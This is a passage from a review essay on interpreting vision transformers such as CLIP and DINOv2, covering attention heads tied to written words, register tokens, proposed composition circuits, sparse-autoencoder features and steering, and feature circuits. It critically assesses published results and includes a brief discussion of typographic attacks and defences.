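Joseph called one attention head the "Cat-Dog Decider Head", but asked whether it would behave the same way in other pictures with both animals. A proper test would use many such pictures, measure how the intervention changes the gap between the cat and dog logits, and repeat it on other heads for comparison. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so it is still unknown whether the head compares cats with dogs, detects cats, or responds to faces and ears generally.

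Recent work on language models gives a reason to doubt the name. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at Anthropic for viewing what an attention head does across a large, varied body of text, and concludes that a head's behaviour there "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". One head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which earlier research had identified as measuring line width, also linked the two halves of split years, such as 1 and 776, and the pieces of long words. Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, had no such questions among its strongest examples and seemed to help the model repeat relevant material from earlier in the text.

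Luger and colleagues also traced a case in which a head attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there. Attention patterns can mislead researchers in the same way in ViTs. Vilas and colleagues had found that background patches often carry the main object's label, so a head that attends to a patch of carpet may be collecting information about the cat. Gandelsman's patch contributions have this weakness too, because they credit the patch the head reads from, even if the information came from another patch.

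### Heads that carry written words

The best test so far of a head's role in CLIP concerns typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object or picture. For example, CLIP may classify a banana with "firearm" written on it as a firearm. Joseph, Gandelsman, Lorenz Hufe and others tried a defence based on SAEs in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025). In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible.

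They first trained linear probes on the CLS token and found that information about the depicted object built up gradually over the layers, while information about the written word rose sharply in the second half of the network. To find the source of the word information, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention from the CLS token to the patches fell on the text. This share was far higher in a few heads than in the rest.

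The researchers then switched heads off in order of score, setting their output to zero for the CLS token only. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. In ViT-B, they switched off 8 of 144 heads. Accuracy on images with misleading words rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 75%. Across five model sizes, accuracy on images with misleading words rose by 17 to 22 percentage points.

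Hufe and colleagues had chosen the heads using images of the same kind, so some improvement was expected. But ViT-L also improved on photographs with words on sticky notes, from 54.4% to 71.0%. The edited models also became much worse at reading, with ViT-B dropping from 55.5% to 25.0% on one word-recognition test. This is a drawback for users but good evidence that these heads carry information about written words.

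A second intervention left the heads on and changed only how they distributed the CLS token's attention. Each head's attention weights for that token must add up to one, and when the image contains no text, these heads tend to put more weight on the CLS token itself. Shifting weight to the CLS token weakened the attacks, and shifting it to the patches strengthened them.

The head with the highest score in ViT-B also passed an informal version of the HeadVis check. Its attention to the patches was usually low on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the researchers found that the photographs where it was high contained incidental text such as watermarks. This is more than anyone has shown for the cat-dog head, although it covers only one head and one dataset.

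At every model size, detecting and blurring the text gave higher accuracy on attacked images than editing the model did, with 79.6% against 68.8% in ViT-G. However, blurring has to run on every image, while the model needs editing only once. The edit also protects only the CLS token, and many multimodal language models take in the patch tokens as well, which still contain the written word.

### Registers and global information

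Some patch tokens carry less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that about 2% of the tokens in a large DINOv2 model had vectors roughly ten times longer than the others. These tokens usually sat on plain background. Linear probes predicted a patch's position and pixels less accurately from these tokens than from normal ones, but identified the whole image much more accurately. A probe on one normal patch token named the type of aircraft in 17% of pictures, compared with 79% for a probe on one of the long tokens.

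Darcet and colleagues inferred that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store global information. When they trained models with a few register tokens, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared, which made the attention maps cleaner. Joseph and Nanda then asked how information gets into such tokens and what would break without them.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid, Efros and Gandelsman (2025) traced the long tokens to particular neurons. In a CLIP ViT-B/16, the tokens appeared after the MLP in layer 6, and fewer than ten of that layer's neurons were consistently very active at their positions. To test whether such neurons were the cause, the researchers copied each one's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The long token moved to the chosen patch, and so did the CLS token's attention. Doing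 this to random neurons had little effect.

They then added a blank token to the input and moved the neurons' activity there, without retraining the model. In DINOv2, this raised the accuracy of a standard method for finding objects from the model's internal vectors from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. CLIP hardly improved on that test. Setting the neurons to zero without moving their activity elsewhere lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the long tokens somewhere.

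Another defence against typographic attacks uses a text detector to locate the patches that contain written words, then overwrites those patches inside the model. This reduced the success rate of attacks on CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text. Hufe's method instead stops certain attention heads from carrying the word.

The neurons explain only part of how registers work. They belong to an MLP layer, so they can create a place to store information but can't gather it from the rest of the image. Jiang and colleagues left the role of attention layers to later work.

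A clean attention map can misrepresent what the CLS token receives from attention. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) studied four sizes of DINOv2 with trained registers. In the last attention layer, they let the CLS token attend only to patches or only to registers, and compared the results with the normal output. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, the registers reproduced it better. For one photograph, the map over the patches looked clean, but the patches' contribution to the CLS token was almost unrelated to the layer's full attention output (a cosine similarity of −0.009).

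The largest model without registers had a similar problem. Its CLS token was already close to its final state before the last layer, and the residual stream carried it forward. In both cases the global information must have come from patches at earlier layers than the one people usually plot. Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and adding the CLS token only at the end. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) keeps the CLS token throughout but processes it differently from the patches, which also improved the patches' local information.

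### Is there an induction head for images?

The clearest example of heads working together is the induction head in language models, which continues a repeated pattern, [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If a text has mentioned "Sonia Joseph" and the current word is "Sonia", the head raises the probability of "Joseph". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the token after it, so the position of "Joseph" also stores the fact that "Sonia" came before. The second attends to the token whose stored predecessor matches the current word, in this case "Joseph", and copies that token to the output. Researchers can test for this with repeated sequences of random tokens, where no other knowledge would help.

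This definition mostly doesn't apply to a ViT. Attention runs in both directions, so there is no unseen token to predict, and a patch has up to eight neighbours rather than a single "next" one. A ViT head might still perform the more general operation of finding a similar patch and copying something from beside it. Models trained to fill in missing patches seem a better place to look for this, since copying from elsewhere in the image would help them fill a gap in a repeating pattern such as wallpaper.

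Ethan Goldfarb, another of Joseph's later co-authors, proposed a different counterpart, the composition circuit, which also has two heads. An early "modular" head attends to the patches surrounding a given patch in several directions. A later "composition" head combines what the first gathers into the central patch's token, where an MLP layer might recognise that a green diagonal next to a curved green shape is part of a grasshopper. Heads that attend to neighbouring patches exist in the early layers of ViT-B/32, but Goldfarb had not yet looked for the composition head. As support, he pointed to the attention maps for one picture of a truck, which were local in the early layers and became global from about layer 8 or 9.

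A simpler account also predicts that pattern. A head that attends to neighbouring patches already copies their values into the central token, so one head can combine them. Induction needs two heads because the second head's attention depends on what the first one wrote. Establishing a composition circuit would require showing the same dependence, for example by switching off the modular head and checking whether a later head stops attending to the right patches. No one appears to have published such a test. In the video experiments at Meta, blocking nearby attention damaged the encoding of motion, which shows that local attention can matter but doesn't identify a second head.

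Goldfarb's argument assumes that a ViT must have some way of turning edges and colours into concepts. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) provides evidence that much of this can happen without moving information between patches. Murphy trained small ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes while penalising the information that attention heads passed on. A model with no attention, which processed each patch alone and averaged the results, reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for a normal one. A search for a composition circuit in such a model would therefore have to focus on the remaining nine points. Murphy's method could help to find it, because only a few heads become active when the penalty is high, which leaves far fewer candidates to test.

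## Sparse features in vision transformers and the circuits built from them

Many neurons in a ViT respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher who finds an important neuron often can't say what it represents. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are present in any one patch, their directions can overlap slightly without much confusion. Each neuron then overlaps with many features and fires for all of them.

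An SAE tries to recover the separate features. Prisma's SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 rewrite an activation $x$ of 768 numbers using a dictionary of 49,152 directions, 64 for each original dimension:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{49152} f_j(x)\,n_j + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $n_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $f_j(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a fixed offset, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the SAE fails to reproduce. Training makes this error small, while a penalty on the feature activations pushes most of them to zero. A Top-K SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations.

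Two posts from 2024 were early attempts to apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to CLIP. Hugo Fry trained an SAE on the CLS token of a large CLIP encoder and found features for subjects as specific as animals eating other animals. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Gytis Daujotas (2024) applied an SAE to CLIP's final image vectors and fed edited versions of the vectors to an image generator. For 88% of 200 randomly chosen features, a human rater judged that the generated picture clearly showed the intended change. About 105,000 of this SAE's 163,840 features never became active.

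### How sparse the features are

L0, the number of features active for one token, shows how much an SAE has simplified the original vector. In April 2025, Prisma's developers reported an L0 of roughly 500 or more for CLIP's patch tokens, against 12 to 74 for tokens in GPT-2 Small, a language model. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, by Joseph and several of the same collaborators, reports a range of 300 to 700, with the highest values in the centre of the image. An L0 of 500 is a modest simplification at best, because the original vector has only 768 numbers.

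Several things could explain the gap. A patch of a photograph may contain more information than a fragment of a word, which is how Joseph's team interpreted the high values in the centre. The unusually long patch tokens, which hold information about the whole image, also make L0 vary widely between patches. The CLS token starts out about as sparse as a language token but becomes much less sparse around layers 6 and 7.

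L0 also depends on the training settings. For SAEs trained on the MLP output of CLIP's first block, making the sparsity penalty ten times weaker raised L0 from 57 to 598 and the share of variance reproduced from 89% to 99%. A fair comparison would therefore hold reconstruction quality fixed. An SAE for the fourth block that also reproduced about 89% of the variance had an L0 of 973, so depth makes a large difference even within one model. Better training methods might lower these L0 values. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes the difficulty of achieving both sparsity and accurate reconstruction to existing methods, and proposes an SAE that learns features in a hierarchy.

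### Whether an SAE can improve the model

Prisma's developers also reported that replacing CLIP's activations with an SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss. The usual score compares this loss with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one CLIP SAE scored 135.77%.

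This score probably means little, because CLIP's normal loss was barely better than guessing. Its normal loss was 6.762, and its loss with zeroed activations was 6.908, which equals the loss from guessing uniformly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ln 1000). A loss of 6.762 corresponds to a probability of about 0.12% for the correct class, compared with 0.10% from guessing, yet CLIP classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly.

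Judging from the published tables, the calculation probably left out CLIP's temperature, a learned factor of about 100 that multiplies the cosine similarities before the model turns them into probabilities. Without it, a similarity of 0.30 for the right caption and 0.15 for all the others gives almost equal probabilities. If the temperature was left out, the score of 135.77% reflects a fall in loss of only about 0.05, measured against a gap of 0.146, and need not mean that CLIP gave more correct answers.

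Most other measurements show the opposite. The steering paper also lists 24 SAEs for the same CLIP model, all of which raised the loss. The model's normal loss in that list is about 3.41, evidently calculated differently. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025), an independent study from Rutgers University, found that reconstructions usually lowered CLIP's accuracy, in the worst case from 56.6% to 30.6%.

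DINO provides better evidence for the claim. Its loss is on a normal scale and fell by less than 1%, from 1.885 to 1.869, when the SAE replaced layer 7. An SAE trained on ImageNet may discard variation that is useless for ImageNet, which would help slightly on that dataset and might hurt on others.

### Steering CLIP with its features

In the steering paper, Joseph's team tested whether individual features affect CLIP's answers. They set one feature to a high value in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for a vocabulary of 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is close to 1 if the feature moves all the probability to one word, and about 0.1 if it spreads the probability evenly over ten words.

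Of 12,000 features tested in layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly everything to a single word, such as "dragon". Another feature promoted a group of related words, including "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". The score doesn't measure whether the words are related, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would also score above 0.1.

The features reached about 550 words, or 11% of the vocabulary, while neurons reached about 50, or 1%. Each figure comes from a quarter of the available components, or about 12,000 features and 192 neurons. Neurons reached more words per component, so the SAE's advantage comes from having many more features. At that rate, all the neurons together could reach at most about 200 words, which is still far fewer than the features reached.

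Joseph's team then used the features to remove unwanted associations. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, CLIP's judgement of gender depends partly on whether the person is blond. The researchers found the features that were more active for blond people and set them to zero. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 77.78% to 81.11% in the best layers. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads the model about the bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.43% to 24.61%. Removing neurons chosen the same way helped little on CelebA and not at all on Waterbirds, and removing random features did no better.

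These gains are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a group of 180 photographs, so the improvement is six more correct answers. The figures are also the best results across several SAEs and 12 layers. When the researchers allowed accuracy for other groups to drop by up to 4%, the best results rose to 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds. Gandelsman had achieved larger gains on Waterbirds by removing whole attention heads, though in different CLIP models.

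To defend against typographic attacks, the team switched off 495 last-layer features linked to written words, which lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points. They compared this with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token before each class name in CLIP's text encoder. The table shows accuracy on three sets of attacked images.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
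|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The SAE alone beats the earlier defence only on PAINT, by one point. Combining the two methods matches or beats the earlier defence on all three, which makes sense because one method changes the text encoder and the other changes the image encoder.

Later work obtained larger effects, but it is less clear that the features deserve the credit. Chatzoudis and colleagues amplified all the active features in CLIP's CLS token and improved accuracy on nine datasets by up to 4.12 percentage points, without using labels. Their own algebra shows that the edited vector, before rescaling, is

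$$x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha\,\varepsilon(x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, $b$ is roughly the average activation, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the SAE's error. With a perfect SAE the last term would vanish, leaving an edit that simply pushes each image away from the average one. Nobody needs a dictionary of features for that.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also amplified selected features, using similar images with known labels as a guide, and gained up to 21.44 points. Steering with CLIP's ordinary vectors did about as well overall, scoring slightly worse on one dataset (84.1% against 85.4%) and better on another (84.1% against 81.6%). The selected features were more useful on a dataset of bird species when the labels were CLIP's own guesses.

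Edits to CLIP also affect models built on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that editing SAE features in a CLIP image encoder can steer the text produced by LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, without changing LLaVA itself.

### A catalogue of 6,600 features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Yonsei University, working independently of Prisma, conducted the largest survey of what ViT features represent. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, they trained Top-K SAEs on the residual stream of an ordinary ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, and labelled 200 features per layer by hand, 6,600 in all.

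To check whether features were easier to understand than neurons, the researchers mixed examples of both, hid which was which, and rated each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no expertise in the field rated examples in the same way. Both groups rated features higher than neurons in every layer. Scores were generally lowest in the middle layers, where features often represented things that are hard to recognise at first, such as vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

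Early layers looked uninterpretable in previous work partly because researchers displayed whole images. Many early features respond to a single patch, so Kim and colleagues also displayed that patch, which made simple colours, lines and textures visible. This helps explain the poor logit lens readings that surprised Joseph. An early layer can represent a green patch or a diagonal line, but ImageNet has no class for either, so the lens returns an unrelated class such as "bagel".

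Some of these features resemble ones in convolutional networks, an older kind of image model that applies the same small filters at every position. Researchers had found neurons in one such network, InceptionV1, that respond to curves at particular angles. In 2024, Liv Gorton used SAEs to find curve detectors in InceptionV1 that the earlier work had missed. Kim and colleagues drew artificial curves at many angles and found matching detectors in the second layer of the ViT. Each responded most strongly to one angle, and together they covered the full circle. The resemblance is limited because early ViT features are tied to the patch grid. For example, one detector for L-shaped corners stops responding when the corner falls across two patches.

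The ViT also has position detectors, which respond to a particular place in the image regardless of what is there. The researchers found them by measuring how much a patch's position reveals about whether a feature is active. Early detectors pick out single patches, rows or columns, much like the corner and edge patterns that Joseph and Nanda saw in attention heads. Together the detectors cover the whole image.

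### From features to circuits

Kim and colleagues next connected the features of neighbouring layers. For an earlier feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, they estimated the importance of the link as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the average logit, and $u'$ is the feature's median value across the dataset. As an invented example, suppose that raising "whiskers" by 1 raises "cat's face" by 0.4, and that raising "cat's face" by 1 raises the tabby score by 0.5. If "whiskers" is 3 above its median, the link is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. The researchers pick the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and so on back to the start.

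Their circuit for a photograph of a tabby cat is the closest anyone has come to the cat circuit that Joseph and Nanda asked for. Counting layers from 0, features for fur texture appear in layer 1 and for whiskers in layer 2. In layer 8, features for whiskers and for a cat's eye feed into one for a cat's face in layer 9. Layer 9 also has features for stripes and animal fur, which help activate a "tabby cat" feature in layer 10. In another circuit, features for colour contrasts combine into line detectors, and these combine into the curve detectors, as in InceptionV1.

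To measure how well such circuits account for the model, Kim and colleagues kept only the circuit and set everything else to its median value. If $m(C)$ is the resulting score, $m(G)$ the score of the complete model and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with nothing kept, faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

They averaged this over circuits of many sizes and 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

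| Circuit made from | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

Features clearly work better than neurons. But the averages include circuits far larger than the tabby diagram, which shows only three features per layer, so we can't conclude that the diagram explains 94% of the decision. The circuits can also include the SAE's error, which has no interpretation, as a component. In a circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the error seems to contribute significantly to the features formed at two of the steps between layers.

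An experiment on misleading associations gives more direct evidence that individual features matter. Freight cars in ImageNet are often covered in graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph had a graffiti feature feeding into "freight car", alongside features for wheels and containers. The researchers used one photograph per class to find a similar feature for each of seven classes, then switched these features off. The model's score for telling images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. A method that analyses all the training images in each class scored 0.917.

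These circuits leave out most of what the 2024 post asked about attention. Kim and colleagues averaged each feature over all tokens, because tracking every pair of tokens would have made the circuits too large to read. The tabby circuit therefore can't show whether the whiskers and the eye were in the right places, or which patch supplied them. It also goes directly from one layer's residual stream to the next, so it doesn't identify the heads that brought the information together. The circuit hasn't been linked to the cat-dog head, though both are evidence about the same kind of decision. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* leaves the CLS token's interactions with other tokens to future work.

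### Is CLIP easier to interpret?

The comparison by Kim and colleagues does not support the common hunch, which Joseph and Nanda had noted, that CLIP is easier to interpret than an ordinary ViT. All three models had a similar mix of features, moving from colours and lines to objects, and CLIP's circuits were the least faithful. The test may favour the ordinary ViT, though, because that model learned ImageNet's classes and the researchers trained and tested the SAEs on ImageNet. Also, faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, not how easily a person can understand the circuit.

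CLIP's components are easier to name because researchers can compare its image vectors with captions, as Gandelsman did for attention heads. For SAE features, this would be simplest if the same feature responded to a photograph of a dog and to the word "dog", but researchers mostly don't find this. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, describe a dictionary in which each concept belongs to either images or text, and "cross-modal bridges" connect the concepts. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) likewise reports that when SAEs are applied to an already trained CLIP model, most features respond only to images or only to text.

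CLIP's training helps explain this, because the contrastive loss doesn't require a photograph and its caption to have identical vectors. Even if all the image vectors are in one region and all the caption vectors are in another, each image can still be more similar to its own caption than to other captions. An SAE trained to reconstruct both may then learn one feature for pictures of dogs and another for text about dogs.

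Researchers have tried two remedies. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) changes the SAE so that images and texts with the same meaning get similar features. If this works well, the original CLIP already contained the shared structure and ordinary SAEs missed it. *Sparse CLIP* builds sparsity into CLIP's training and obtains features that respond to both images and text. Because this produces a different model, the result doesn't show what the original CLIP contained.

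A third approach takes its labels from a language model. Because visual concepts are hard to label, *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains the connection between an image encoder and a language model so that image tokens fit the language model's existing SAE features, which already have labels. This avoids the need for a separate vision SAE. However, the labels describe the image tokens after they pass through a connection trained to make them fit those features, and anything in the image encoder without a counterpart among the language features could still go unnamed.
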